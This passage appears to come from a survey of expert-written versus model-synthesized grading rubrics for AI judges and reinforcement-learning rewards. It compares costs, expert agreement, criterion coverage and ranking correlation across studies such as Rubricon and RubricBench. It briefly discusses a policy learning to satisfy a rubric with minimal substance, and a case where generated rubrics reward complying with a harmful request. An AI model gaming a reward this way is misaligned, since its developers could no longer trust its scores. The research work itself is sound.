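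Projects also differ in what they mean by an expert. *Xpertbench* (2026), a benchmark of 1,346 professional tasks, used experts who had at least three years of practical experience and had passed an examination in their field and a trial assignment. In *ResearchRubrics* (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), an expert is someone with a strong science or engineering background who is good at designing tasks, and not necessarily a specialist in the subject, so its human-written rubrics don't always contain specialist knowledge.

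Sharma and colleagues banned criteria written by models, but they also tested having a model rewrite the experts' criteria by adding qualifiers and examples. The judge's agreement with human graders fell from 0.72–0.76 to 0.51–0.56 on a scale from 0 to 1. Short examples within the experts' own criteria raised agreement by one to three points. The rewriting probably changed what some criteria meant. If the human grades were based on the original wording, that change alone would explain part of the drop, whichever version was better.

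### What one rubric costs

Shah and colleagues recorded 919 clinician hours over five months, which would cost $91,900 at the $100 an hour they assume. That works out to 17.7 minutes and about $29.50 for each of the 3,108 accepted rubrics (their dataset table lists 3,060). The clinicians' own estimate was similar, with a median of 18 minutes per case. OpenAI's o3 wrote one rubric for each of the 823 cases for about $14 in total, or $0.02 each, which on these figures is more than a thousand times cheaper.

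But the two prices don't cover the same work. The 919 hours include training the clinicians, reading the cases, ranking the notes, writing and checking the rubrics, and a side task of guessing which cases were synthetic. The model received the case materials without the sample notes, and its rubrics were not tested against the acceptance rule. Testing them would have required little work beyond the scoring, because the clinicians had already marked the best and worst notes. Without that test, it is unknown how many of o3's 823 rubrics would have passed. Only about half of the clinicians' rubrics did.

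The cost per rubric also depends on which rubrics are counted. Dividing all the hours by only the 1,646 rubrics that Shah and colleagues used gives 33.5 minutes and about $56 per rubric. A developer who can use every accepted rubric will pay the lower price, but one who needs a fixed number per prompt and sets the rest aside will pay closer to $56.

The count of 3,108 rubrics may include some written by o3. According to the companion paper, 2,469 of them went into the experiments, which equals the clinicians' 1,646 plus o3's 823. If the 3,108 does include o3's rubrics, the clinicians' price per accepted rubric rises to about $40.

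The price for o3 is also an estimate. It used about 2.05 million input tokens at $2 per million and 1.23 million output tokens at $8 per million, which comes to $13.94. Shah and colleagues say they allowed five times as many tokens to cover the model's hidden reasoning. If the 1.23 million already includes that allowance, the total is right. If not, o3 cost about $53, or six cents per rubric. Even then, the clinicians' rubrics, at $56 each, cost about 860 times as much.

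Other projects report much higher costs, mainly because they count more work.

| Project | Work included | Cost per prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Shah and colleagues | Reading the case, ranking notes, writing and checking the rubric | 18 to 34 minutes per rubric, or $29.50 to $56 |
| *LexRubric* | Reference answer and rubric, three rounds with a different expert each time | about $177 |
| *ProfBench* | Inventing the task, writing the rubric, grading three responses | 10 to 20 hours |
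| *ResearchRubrics* | Building the whole benchmark | about 28 hours |

The *LexRubric* figure is the most useful of these for pricing a rubric, because it is what the developers paid. Each expert received $44.1 to $73.5 per question, depending on difficulty, and the total for 872 questions was about $154,000. The final benchmark kept only 649 of them, so each question kept cost about $237. The rubrics average 19 criteria, almost four times the clinicians' median.

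*ProfBench* (Wang, Jung and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of 80 tasks in physics, chemistry, finance and consulting, doesn't give its annotators' hourly pay, and says only that it often exceeded full-time pay in their professions. The annotators had to justify every criterion in writing, and reviewers could send the work back several times. The figure of 28 hours per prompt for *ResearchRubrics* comes from dividing more than 2,800 hours of labour by 101 prompts. That is over an hour per criterion, but it includes writing the prompts, which isn't necessary for someone who already has training questions.

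### A budget for 20,000 prompts

Gunjal and colleagues' medical training set has about 20,000 questions, a realistic size for estimating a budget. Writing one rubric per question would cost about $400 with o3. With clinicians, it would cost $590,000 at the lower price and $1.12 million at the higher one. At the rate the *LexRubric* developers paid, it would cost $3.5 million, including 20,000 reference answers. Chen and colleagues call the cost of expert authorship prohibitive in their survey, and any of these three expert totals would be prohibitive for most academic groups.

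Time may be as big an obstacle as money. The clinicians' rubrics would take 5,900 to 11,200 hours. Twenty people working at the pace of Shah and colleagues' group would need two and a half to five years. To finish in five months at the slower rate, a developer would need about 240 clinicians, nearly as many as the 262 physicians who worked on HealthBench.

Training also requires a judge, which costs the same whoever wrote the rubrics, provided that the rubrics are of similar length. In the companion paper, scoring roughly 216,000 pairs of note and rubric cost about $10,000, or 4.6 cents per pair. At that rate, if the policy writes 16 responses to each of 20,000 prompts, scoring all 320,000 responses in a single pass through the data would cost about $15,000.

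| Who writes the rubrics | Writing | Judging, one pass | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3, $0.02 each | $400 | $15,000 | $15,400 |
| Clinicians, $29.50 each | $590,000 | $15,000 | $605,000 |
| Clinicians, $56 each | $1,120,000 | $15,000 | $1,135,000 |

With judging included, the project costs about 40 to 75 times as much with clinicians' rubrics as with a language model's. After five passes, the ratio at the lower price is about 9. Cheaper judges would raise the ratio again. Wang and colleagues found that an open model came within 1.5 points of the best reasoning judge on their measure, at 1.2 per cent of its cost.

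A developer can also pay for a small amount of expert time. If a clinician spent five minutes checking each of o3's rubrics, the checking would cost about $8 per rubric, or $167,000 for the whole set, and would account for nearly all of the total cost. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) at Google Research instead had medical experts curate one shared collection of just over 100 criteria, and a language model selects the relevant ones for each question. The experts' work doesn't grow with the number of prompts, but no expert writes criteria for the particular patient.

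### How far experts agree

Agreement is highest when one expert only has to approve another's criteria. Independent experts who reviewed the finished PRBench criteria judged 93.9 per cent of them justified, giving a short reason for each judgement. *ProfBench* reviewers, who saw earlier drafts, marked 41.4 per cent of the criteria as needing improvement. Much of the difference is probably due to the timing of the reviews. A reviewer who sees a finished rubric may also accept it too readily and overlook what is missing, which is why Sharma and colleagues refused to start from drafts written by a model.

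Experts agree less when they have to apply the criteria. Akyürek and colleagues had two experts grade responses to 101 tasks, and their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 for chance, 1 for perfect), was 0.589. Two OpenAI models agreed with the experts slightly more than the experts agreed with each other (about 0.60). In *ProfBench* a similar statistic reached 0.912, perhaps because many of its criteria are met by stating one specific fact.

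Agreement on HealthBench was closer to that on PRBench, with physicians agreeing with one another on 55 to 75 per cent of judgments, depending on the criteria. Borgohain and Mariathas traced only 2.4 per cent of the variation in verdicts to who was grading, 15.8 per cent to the criterion, and the remaining 82 per cent to the particular case or chance. Physicians mostly agreed on clearly good and clearly bad responses and split on borderline ones. Missing context or ambiguous phrasing in the conversation more than doubled the odds of a split, while genuine medical uncertainty had no detectable effect. Better-specified questions might therefore reduce disagreement, but not by much, because missing context and ambiguous phrasing explain only about 3 per cent of the variation.

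All these experts were looking at the same criteria. Shah and colleagues measured agreement when each expert writes a separate rubric, in seven experiments, each with a different version of Hyperscribe. Each time, OpenAI and Anthropic models produced ten notes per case, and the judge ranked the notes once with each clinician's rubric and once with o3's. The table gives the median Kendall's tau between the rankings.

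| Experiment | Median note score | Two clinicians | Clinician and o3 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Baseline | 84.0 | 0.55 | 0.39 | −0.16 |
| 2. New prompts and guardrails | 83.9 | 0.51 | 0.36 | −0.15 |
| 3. Structured parameters | 83.6 | 0.57 | 0.44 | −0.13 |
| 4. Detection by section | 83.3 | 0.47 | 0.34 | −0.13 |
| 5. Newer models | 94.7 | 0.38 | 0.45 | +0.07 |
| 6. Cheaper models for simple steps | 94.8 | 0.43 | 0.46 | +0.03 |
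| 7. Shorter prompts | 94.3 | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.00 |

Ten notes form 45 pairs. Ignoring ties, a tau of 0.55, the highest figure for clinicians, means that two clinicians' rubrics ordered about 35 pairs the same way and about ten differently. A tau of 0.39 means they ordered about 31 the same way. Two qualified experts' rubrics can therefore give a policy noticeably different rewards for the same responses, and a synthesized rubric that disagrees with one clinician's isn't necessarily worse than one a second clinician would have written.

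In the first four experiments, o3's rubrics clearly agreed less with a clinician's rubrics than another clinician's did. In the last three, they agreed as well or slightly better. Shah and colleagues attribute part of this change to "ceiling compression". If three notes should score 60, 75 and 90, two rubrics can differ by five points on each note and still rank them identically. If the notes should score 94, 95 and 97, the same differences can reverse the order. As the notes improved, the typical margin between them shrank from 17–24 points to 8–9, and at least a quarter of all scores reached 100, where a rubric can no longer separate the notes. The judge also adds noise. When it scored notes repeatedly with the same clinician's rubric, the scores for one in twenty notes differed by eight points or more, about the size of the new margin.

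Agreement between clinicians and o3 rose from 0.34–0.44 to 0.42–0.46, although ceiling compression should have reduced it too. Shah and colleagues conclude that the model's rubrics also became better at ranking. But all seven experiments used the same o3 rubrics. Only the notes changed, so any improvement must come from how well the rubrics suited the new notes. Agreement also didn't rise steadily, since it was higher in experiment 3 than in experiment 7.

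One possible explanation is that the clinicians wrote their criteria while looking at particular notes. If they concentrated on faults that newer models no longer make, their rubrics would separate the newer notes less well. The model wrote its criteria without any notes, so they couldn't become outdated in this way. Shah and colleagues don't test this explanation, but it would matter for training, where the policy's responses keep changing after the experts have finished writing.

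Matching a second clinician is also a lower standard than it sounds. Each clinician's ranking is partly idiosyncratic, so two clinicians should agree less with each other than either would with a perfect rubric. If scores are roughly normally distributed and the two clinicians' errors are independent, a perfect rubric would reach a tau of about 0.61 to 0.69 with a single clinician in the first four experiments and 0.54 to 0.58 in the last three. The model's rubrics were below that in every experiment. These estimates are rough, because the scores bunch near 100 and the clinicians shared two prescribed criteria and perhaps similar starter rubrics.

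Shah and colleagues argue that synthesized rubrics are most reliable when scores are compressed, because that is when the rubrics matched the clinicians. But the rubrics matched partly because the clinicians agreed less in those conditions. Such disagreement would be harmful in GRPO training, because GRPO gives scores of 94, 95 and 97 the same advantages as scores of 40, 50 and 70. An uncertain ranking of nearly equal responses therefore affects the update as much as an obvious ranking.

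The study covers one product in the record system of one company, Canvas Medical, which paid for the annotation. Four of the authors work for the company as employees or contractors, and the other five were among the clinicians who wrote rubrics. The authors say that similar rankings don't make two rubrics clinically equivalent, and they recommend using both kinds together. The rubrics assess only whether a note faithfully records the visit, not whether the clinician made the right decision. This makes the generator's task easier, because the transcript already contains most of what a good note should say, whereas the warfarin patient's question comes with no such text.

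## Comparisons of criteria and of the rankings they produce

Synthesized rubrics can cover about 90% of an expert's criteria, but in the largest ranking study, their rankings of responses agree only moderately with those from the experts' rubrics.

### Matching criteria one by one

*DOGBENCH* (Liu, Silva and colleagues, 2026) matched criteria for software documentation. The benchmark gives an AI agent either a change to an open-source program or a report of a gap in the program's documentation. The agent has to write the needed documentation edit, called a patch, which is then scored with a rubric.

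Their method of synthesizing rubrics is far more elaborate than a single query. An agent running GPT-5.6 Sol researches the change on the internet and can install and run the software. The procedure turns the agent's findings into criteria and compares several candidate patches to find differences that the criteria miss. A model from another family then audits the draft, and the two models exchange arguments about disputed criteria. In one case, the dispute was over whether a detail about web addresses was something a good patch includes or only a bonus, and the author model accepted the auditor's position.

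For the comparison, the maintainers who run the software projects wrote ordinary review comments on anonymous patches. Claude Sonnet 4.6 drafted a rubric from each maintainer's comments, and the maintainer then edited it and approved every criterion. This took 30 minutes to an hour per rubric. The maintainers did not see the synthesized rubrics while they worked, and the rubric agents never saw the maintainers' rubrics.

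Across 23 tasks, the synthesized rubrics covered 220 of the maintainers' 242 criteria (90.9 per cent), omitted 17 and conflicted with five. The maintainers' rubrics covered only 216 of the 361 synthesized criteria (59.8 per cent), omitted 137 and conflicted with eight.

Several features of the study probably raised the coverage. The synthesized rubrics are longer, with about 16 criteria per task against the maintainers' 10 or 11, and partial matches counted toward coverage. A generator can also check facts about software by running commands, whereas it can't check a drug's effects by giving it to a patient.

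Of the 137 synthesized criteria without a counterpart, 76 were routine or defensive checks that reviewers often leave unstated, such as following the project's formatting conventions or not inventing commands. When the experts later read the synthesized rubrics, they often agreed with criteria they hadn't thought of. This follow-up was small and informal, but maintainers do overlook things. Liu and colleagues list four patches that maintainers accepted even though the instructions don't work. One stores a login credential in one part of a computing cluster and then updates a program in another part, where the program can't reach the credential.

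In *ADARUBRIC* (Ding, 2026), five domain experts directly rated rubrics for 60 tasks in which an AI agent browses websites, calls software tools or works with code and databases. On a scale from 1 to 5, the synthesized rubrics scored 4.3 for relevance, 4.2 for lack of overlap and 4.1 for completeness, while rubrics designed by experts scored 4.6, 4.4 and 4.5. A generic rubric of helpfulness, safety and fluency scored 1.6 for completeness, much further below the experts' rubrics than the synthesized ones were.

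The synthesized rubrics fell short mainly on edge cases. They sometimes lacked dimensions that experts included for CAPTCHAs, the puzzles websites use to keep out bots, and for rate limits, which restrict how many requests a program may send. Such an omission can look minor in an average rating but may decide the outcome on tasks where the problem comes up. Ding's rubrics consist of about five broad dimensions for a type of task, each scored from 1 to 5, so the result applies only loosely to rubrics written for a single prompt. The ratings also don't test whether a rubric scores responses correctly.

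### What a match can show

A synthesized criterion without an expert counterpart may be wrong or trivial, or the expert may have forgotten it. Dhole and Agichtein (2026), in *RubricRAG*, count all such criteria as "hallucinations". In DOGBENCH that label would apply both to the formatting checks and to the additions that maintainers later accepted. The share of synthesized criteria that experts also wrote is therefore a poor measure of the synthesized criteria's quality.

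A match between a model's criterion and an expert's is weak evidence that the two are equivalent, because it depends on how strict the matching rule is. *Feedback-to-Rubrics* (2026) tells its judge to ignore differences in wording, order and granularity if the concern is the same. Under that rule, "gives safe dosing advice" could match a criterion that names the exact maximum dose, although a judge without medical knowledge could apply only the criterion that names the dose.

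*Evaluating Rubric Generation with Interventional Transfer* (Skalnes, Price and colleagues, 2026) measured how much the rule for matching criteria affects the results. Three models wrote rubrics for 105 HealthBench questions, which were compared with the physicians' rubrics using F1, a score that combines coverage with the share of the models' criteria that match an expert's. For the same rubrics, F1 was around 0.5 with one matching instruction and as low as 0.1 with a stricter one. Coverage figures from different papers are therefore comparable only if the papers match criteria in the same way.

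The length of a synthesized rubric also affects how many of the experts' criteria it covers. Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs (2026), in *The Coverage Selection Gap*, synthesized criteria for due diligence, the examination of a company's documents before a deal. Their system searches the documents in several ways, such as going through contracts clause by clause or following one name through all the files. On four test tasks, the full pool of criteria covered 87.6 per cent of those written by senior professionals. When the system had to choose 60 criteria, about as many as the professionals wrote, coverage fell to 34.9 per cent.

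The pool contained the missing criteria, but the system didn't select them. A selection guided by the professionals' rubrics reached the full 87.6 per cent with 60 criteria. A better selection rule might close part of this gap, because the current one favors criteria that resemble many others in the pool, including near-duplicates. The percentages also depend on GPT-5.6 Sol, which both wrote the criteria and judged which ones matched, without any human check.

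An unlimited list can thus achieve high coverage even if its writer hasn't decided what matters, which is the hardest part of the expert's work. In training, if half the points in a rubric are for things no expert would have listed, those points can change which response scores highest, even when the rubric includes every expert criterion. Comparing rankings takes this effect into account.

### How Rubricon builds a rubric

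Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues (2026), in *Rubricon*, compare rankings on four sets of expert-written rubrics. Their own method for synthesizing rubrics starts with sample responses to the prompt, five from a strong model (GPT-5.1) and three from a weak one (Llama-3.1-8B). GPT-5 mini judges every response three times on each criterion, which gives 15 verdicts for the strong model and nine for the weak one. The *strong–weak edge* of a criterion is

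edge = share of "yes" verdicts for the strong model − share of "yes" verdicts for the weak model

The table shows how this might look for four criteria on the warfarin question, with invented verdicts.

| Criterion | Strong model | Weak model | Edge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advises against ibuprofen because of the bleeding risk | 15 of 15 | 3 of 9 | +0.67 |
| Suggests asking a doctor or pharmacist | 15 of 15 | 9 of 9 | 0 |
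| States which headaches need urgent care | 0 of 15 | 0 of 9 | 0 |
| Says that the answer doesn't replace medical advice | 6 of 15 | 6 of 9 | −0.27 |

The average edge of this rubric is 0.10. The warning about ibuprofen separates the models in the expected direction, but the disclaimer separates them in the wrong one, so Rubricon would remove the disclaimer. The other two criteria have the same edge, although every response satisfies one and no response satisfies the other, which is about urgent headaches. The criterion about urgent headaches could become useful once a policy improves, but the edge can't distinguish it from a criterion that is too easy. Tkachenko and colleagues adapted the measure from Shen and colleagues' filter, and both have the weakness of assuming that the stronger model's responses are better.

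In the *generate* stage, GPT-5.1 writes five drafts of the rubric, and Rubricon keeps the one with the highest average edge.

The *add* stage has four steps. Gap fill takes useful criteria from the four rejected drafts. Prompt coverage lists the user's explicit requirements and adds any that the rubric lacks. In negative probing, the model writes the weakest plausible response that still satisfies the whole rubric. A reviewer model that sees this response but not the rubric lists the response's defects, and another query turns them into criteria. Completeness probing repeats this process with a response meant to be excellent, and looks for what is still missing. Negative probing is especially relevant to training because a policy may also learn to satisfy a rubric with as little substance as possible.

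The *prune* stage removes every criterion with an edge below −0.10 and any that a language model rates as too easy for a weak or evasive response to satisfy. Rubricon then repeats the add and prune stages once.

### What each stage contributes

Tkachenko and colleagues collected one response per task from each of eight other models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Some of these are newer and stronger than the model that wrote the rubrics. The same judge scored the eight responses with the synthesized rubric and with the expert's, and Spearman's rho measured the agreement between the two rankings. The table gives the average rho over the four benchmarks after each step.

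| After this step | Criteria per rubric | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| One draft (average of the five) | 20.6 | 0.359 |
| Choice of the best draft | 20.6 | 0.364 |
| Filling gaps from the rejected drafts | 23.9 | 0.362 |
| Checking the user's explicit requirements | 24.6 | 0.362 |
| Probing with a weak response | 28.3 | 0.388 |
| Probing with an excellent response | 31.0 | 0.395 |
| Pruning | 26.7 | 0.408 |
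| Second round of adding and pruning | 32.3 | 0.428 |

Choosing among five drafts by their edge adds only 0.005, although Tkachenko and colleagues call the edge their main signal of whether a rubric separates good responses from bad. The two probes add 0.033, nearly half of the total gain. Looking for ways a response could satisfy the rubric and still be poor apparently helps more than choosing the draft that best separates GPT-5.1 from a much weaker model. The effect of the steps also varies by benchmark. In the first round, pruning raised the correlation from 0.358 to 0.405 on ProfBench but lowered it from 0.376 to 0.354 on ACE, a benchmark of everyday consumer questions.

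Adding criteria without refining them helps less. Tkachenko and colleagues pooled all five drafts into one rubric averaging 103 criteria, which reached 0.402. Rubricon did better with less than a third as many. Tkachenko and colleagues also tried deriving criteria from the differences between responses and an expert's reference answer, but this turned incidental details of the expert's answer into requirements. The bicarbonate rubric, which specifies 150 mEq, has much the same problem.

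In one of their worked examples, a user writes that a friend has eaten peanuts, has a swollen throat and can't breathe properly, and asks whether to "just take over the counter meds". The first draft of the rubric had 19 criteria, and its ranking had a correlation of 0.613 with the physicians' ranking. The add stage contributed four more criteria, and the correlation fell to 0.420. One of the four penalized certainty about the diagnosis, so a response earned a point for saying "could be anaphylaxis" (a life-threatening allergic reaction) but not for firmly identifying it. Pruning removed that criterion and six others, and the correlation rose to 0.925.

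The other six were all prohibitions. One penalized suggesting a delay in calling an ambulance, and another penalized advice that could increase the danger, such as telling the friend to walk or run. Tkachenko and colleagues reason that such errors are unlikely in future responses. Dropping the prohibitions makes sense for ranking eight capable models, because a criterion that all of them satisfy doesn't affect the order. It is riskier in training, because the rubric then gives no penalty if dangerous advice begins to appear. A change that improves rank agreement on current responses can therefore weaken protection against later errors. Some of the lost criteria have positive counterparts in the final rubric, such as stating that over-the-counter medicine isn't enough, but the general one about dangerous advice has none.

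### How well the rankings agree

Tkachenko and colleagues compared Rubricon with the whitened-weights version of Recursive Rubric Decomposition, the splitting method by Shen and colleagues. They also tested an agent based on GPT-5.1 that could choose its own procedure, and two generators trained to write rubrics: one from OpenRubrics, and QSRG, which was trained on human preferences between research reports. The last column gives preference accuracy on RubricBench, a set of 1,147 response pairs with human preferences. It counts only the pairs whose scores differed by more than 0.10.

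| Method | ProfBench | ACE | PRBench | HealthBench | RubricBench, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenRubrics | 0.202 | 0.276 | 0.071 | 0.119 | 57.5 |
| QSRG | 0.361 | 0.225 | 0.226 | 0.172 | 52.9 |
| QSRG with added context | 0.267 | 0.301 | 0.353 | 0.279 | 52.4 |
| Agent | 0.283 | 0.333 | 0.363 | 0.294 | 59.3 |
| Recursive Rubric Decomposition | 0.394 | 0.316 | 0.497 | 0.365 | 58.7 |
| Rubricon | **0.424** | **0.385** | **0.516** | **0.388** | **59.8** |

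Rubricon comes first in every column, but not always by a meaningful margin. ProfBench contributes only 28 tasks, and its standard error is about 0.08, more than twice Rubricon's lead. The half-point lead in preference accuracy is also well within the error. Each method is also tested on different pairs, because each drops the pairs that its own rubrics score too closely. Rubricon's rubrics dropped nearly half of the pairs and got about six in ten of the rest right.

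The methods also differed in their inputs. OpenRubrics and the basic version of QSRG received only the prompt, while the others also received sample responses and any reference material. The reference material included an expert's step-by-step reasoning for PRBench and a human-written response for HealthBench. Rubricon's highest correlation, on PRBench, comes from rubrics informed by that expert reasoning, although Tkachenko and colleagues present the method as needing no human annotation.

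Rubricon's average correlation of 0.428 is modest. Eight responses form 28 pairs, and if scores are roughly normally distributed, the two rubrics would order about 18 pairs the same way and ten differently. Training on the synthesized rubric would often push a policy in the opposite direction from training on the expert's rubric.

Agreement was much higher in DOGBENCH, where the synthesized rubrics and the maintainers' rubrics ordered 85 per cent of patch pairs the same way. That corresponds to a Kendall's tau of about 0.70, ignoring ties. The patches may have differed more in quality than the eight leading models' answers, and facts about software are easier to settle. The two studies share no tasks or responses, so we can't tell from them whether DOGBENCH's higher coverage caused the closer agreement.

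*Rubricon* most needs a second expert-written rubric for each task. Some of the distance between 0.43 and 1 is probably ordinary disagreement between experts, since the two clinicians per case in Shah and colleagues' study also often disagreed, but nobody can say how much without that second rubric. The expert rubrics in the comparison were also selected. For three of the benchmarks, Tkachenko and colleagues required at least ten criteria per rubric, and they excluded ProfBench's chemistry tasks because some of the experts' criteria were vague or inconsistent about numerical precision.

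Like GRPO, rank agreement ignores differences in the overall level of scores. *FinAutoRubric* (2026), a paper on a method for finance, also measures these differences, using the average gap between the two rubrics' scores.

Tkachenko and colleagues work for Handshake AI, which sells expert-made data to AI developers. They recommend that experts always review and improve synthesized rubrics. This advice suits the company's commercial interests, but it is also sensible given their results.

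### When experts' answers fail experts' rubrics

HealthBench includes responses written by physicians. Tkachenko and colleagues had intended to use these responses as reference answers, but found that they don't score highly under HealthBench's physician-written rubrics. They don't report the scores, and they gave the responses to the generator only as examples that might be wrong.

One explanation is that doctors write short answers, while the rubrics reward covering many points. On the peanut question, for example, both published model responses tell the user to call an ambulance at once and use an adrenaline injector if there is one, yet they score only 0.21 and 0.34 on the physicians' rubric. A busy doctor who wrote just those two instructions would have given the most important advice but probably scored poorly. Other possible explanations are that some of the physicians' responses are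 weak, or that physicians disagree about what a good answer needs.

Any of these explanations weakens the expert rubric as a standard. A synthesized rubric that ranks a doctor's brief answer above a model's exhaustive one would lose rank agreement on HealthBench, although many doctors might agree with its ranking. Dhole and Agichtein instead treat HealthBench's human-written answers as examples of good responses and test whether a rubric scores them above deliberately bad ones. If the answers do poorly under the expert rubrics, a failure on that test may reflect flaws in the answers as much as flaws in the rubric.

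### From ranking responses to improving them

A rubric that ranks existing responses well may still be a poor guide to improving them. Skalnes and colleagues tested this directly by editing responses from GPT-5.6 Terra. They had the model make the smallest changes that would satisfy every criterion in one rubric, and then scored the edited response with the other rubric:

transfer = net number of criteria newly satisfied ÷ number of criteria failed before the edit

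Suppose a response fails four of the physicians' criteria, and an edit that makes it satisfy the whole synthesized rubric fixes one of the four and breaks none of the others. Transfer is then 0.25. Skalnes and colleagues also made the reverse edits, changing a response so that it failed every criterion in one rubric, and measured how many criteria it then failed in the other.

Making responses worse on either the synthesized rubrics or the physicians' criteria also made them substantially worse on the other, but improvements hardly transferred. Satisfying the rubrics written by Qwen3.8-27B did not improve responses on the physicians' criteria, and satisfying those by Claude Opus 5 improved them slightly. The older measures, matching and rank correlation, did not reveal this difference, since all three generators had middling scores on both. Skalnes and colleagues conclude that on this task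 synthesized rubrics are mainly useful for detecting a decline in quality.

Part of the asymmetry may come from the test itself. A response that fails every criterion in a sensible rubric has probably lost its main advice, which would lower its score on any other rubric. An edit that adds three missing details and little else can raise the score on another rubric only if that rubric rewards the same details. A policy in training isn't restricted to minimal edits, so it can learn general habits, such as asking about symptoms, that satisfy criteria in many rubrics. It may also start with more basic faults than GPT-5.6 Terra has, and both kinds of rubric are likely to cover those faults.

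The training experiment in *Rubricon* fits this explanation. Tkachenko and colleagues used GRPO to train two copies of Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, on 1,204 HealthBench prompts. They rewarded one copy using Rubricon's rubrics and the other using those of Recursive Rubric Decomposition, the best rival generator. On 500 other HealthBench prompts, scored with the physicians' criteria, the Rubricon copy reached 0.739 and the other 0.708, a difference of 0.0315 (95 per cent interval 0.021 to 0.043). The Rubricon copy scored 20.5 per cent higher than the untrained model, which implies a starting score of about 0.61, so both synthesized rewards clearly improved performance on the physicians' criteria.

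One policy's lead over the other also seems fairly solid, since the gain was similar when GPT-5 mini (0.027) and Claude Sonnet 5 (0.035) rescored the responses. This makes it less likely that the winning policy only learned to score well with Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, which had judged both the training responses and the test. The interval covers variation between prompts but not between training runs, so repeating the training could give a somewhat different gap.

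The experiment doesn't compare synthesized rubrics with expert-written ones, because neither policy was trained on the physicians' rubrics. Tkachenko and colleagues trained on those rubrics earlier to find settings that worked, but they don't report the score. If a policy trained on the physicians' rubrics with the same settings had reached 0.75, Rubricon's rubrics would be a nearly complete substitute on this test, but if it had reached 0.85, they would have produced only slightly more than half of the possible improvement.

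## A test of judges that changes only who wrote the rubric

A judge model picks the better of two responses more often with a rubric written by people than with one it wrote itself. The difference is 22 to 28 percentage points on *RubricBench*, a set of 1,147 response pairs that Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) built to measure this. The judge, the responses and the judging instructions are the same in both cases.

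### The response pairs and the human rubrics

Zhang and colleagues took their pairs from existing collections, such as HelpSteer3 and PPE, and each pair has a label for the response people prefer. They kept a pair only if it was difficult in at least one of three ways. The instruction might combine several requirements, some of them unstated. For example, a request to explain blockchain to grandparents rules out jargon without mentioning it. The worse response might look better because it was at least 1.5 times as long, had neater formatting or sounded more confident and professional. Or the pair might confuse models. To find such pairs, Zhang and colleagues had several judge models explain their verdicts and looked for explanations with at least two kinds of reasoning error.

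General chat makes up 36.5 per cent of the set, coding and STEM (science and mathematics) about 24 per cent each, instruction following 8.8 per cent and safety 7 per cent. The set has no separate category for medicine or law.

Nine annotators wrote the human rubrics. They were practitioners and doctoral students in computer science or related fields with experience evaluating language models, so their expertise is closer to a benchmark designer's than a clinician's. Two annotators independently wrote criteria for each instruction without seeing the responses. A senior reviewer then merged the two versions, keeping only the criteria both annotators agreed on. Each rubric has 2 to 10 unweighted yes-or-no criteria, most often 4 to 6. Further checks removed contradictions and overlaps, and Zhang and colleagues tried some of the safety and reasoning rubrics on other model responses.

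The human rubrics therefore had several authors and rounds of review, while the models' rubrics were mostly single drafts, so the comparison changes the writing process as well as the author.

### No rubric, the judge's own rubric and a human rubric

In the first condition, the judge picks the better response without a rubric. In the second, it writes a rubric from the instruction alone and then applies it. In the third, it applies the human rubric. The table gives preference accuracy in per cent.

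| Judge | No rubric | Its own rubric | Human rubric | Human minus own |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 40.2 | 46.7 | 73.4 | 26.7 |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 38.8 | 57.8 | 84.9 | 27.1 |
| GPT-5.1 | 51.5 | 54.6 | 82.9 | 28.3 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 52.0 | 56.4 | 84.7 | 28.3 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 56.4 | 58.0 | 85.3 | 27.3 |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 56.9 | 59.3 | 84.2 | 24.9 |
| Gemini-3-Pro | 57.3 | 60.4 | 82.5 | 22.1 |

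Six of the seven judges reach 82 to 85 per cent accuracy with human rubrics, although their accuracy without a rubric ranges from 39 to 57 per cent. Rubrics the judges write themselves help much less. DeepSeek-v3.2 gains 19 points, but the other six judges gain between 1.6 and 6.5.

Even these small gains may not be reliable. *Support Vector Rubrics* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested five judges on the same pairs. Self-generated rubrics helped two of them and hurt three, and the average was 57.4 per cent without a rubric and 57.3 with one. GPT-4o-mini without a rubric scored 56.1 per cent in this test but 40.2 in Zhang and colleagues'. Since the model and the pairs were the same, the difference probably comes from the judging prompt or how verdicts were recorded. The advantage of human rubrics is much more stable. With GPT-OSS-120B as the judge, Sun and colleagues measured 59.0 per cent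 with its own rubrics and 83.1 with the human ones.

The advantage also depends on the type of task. Gemini-3-Flash, using a checklist prompt based on OpenRubrics, gained 11 points from human rubrics on instruction following, 19 on STEM, 28 on chat and 29 on coding. Instruction-following prompts tend to state their requirements, so a generator can copy most of what it needs from the prompt.

### Safety

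The gap is widest on the roughly 80 safety pairs. Zhang and colleagues tested eight combinations of model and rubric-writing method, and accuracy with self-generated rubrics was between 25 and 39 per cent. With human rubrics, it was between 89 and 95 per cent. DeepSeek-v3.2 improved greatly overall when it wrote its own rubric, but its accuracy on the safety pairs fell from 33.8 per cent without a rubric to 31.3 per cent with its own.

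In one of these pairs, the user asks for a fetishistic description of a real singer's headless body. The human rubric requires a refusal, but the generated rubric checks for the requested details, so it favors the response that supplies them.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that models often lack the safety awareness to propose a refusal, but their published generation prompt suggests a simpler cause. In it, they describe the generator as a specialist in instruction following and request a checklist to judge whether a response "strictly and accurately follows all directives". Such a checklist is likely to reward obeying a harmful request. The human annotators' guidelines, however, listed safety among the areas a criterion could cover.

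Sun and colleagues' results fit this explanation. In their test, Gemini-3-Flash reached 50 per cent on safety with its own rubrics, about twice its score with the OpenRubrics-style prompt. But 50 per cent is no better than guessing, so rewording the prompt may fix only part of the problem.

Safety pairs are too few to explain the overall gap. Without them, Gemini-3-Flash would still score about 24 points higher with human rubrics than with its own.

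### More drafts and more revision

Zhang and colleagues also tested whether models could close the gap with more computation. Increasing the number of sampled rubrics from 4 to 32 lowered GPT-4o-mini's accuracy from 48.0 to 46.8 per cent, and Gemini-3-Flash stayed at about 57 per cent. Revising the rubric over two further rounds didn't help either, with GPT-4o-mini going from 46.7 to 45.7 per cent and Gemini-3-Flash from 58.0 to 58.2.

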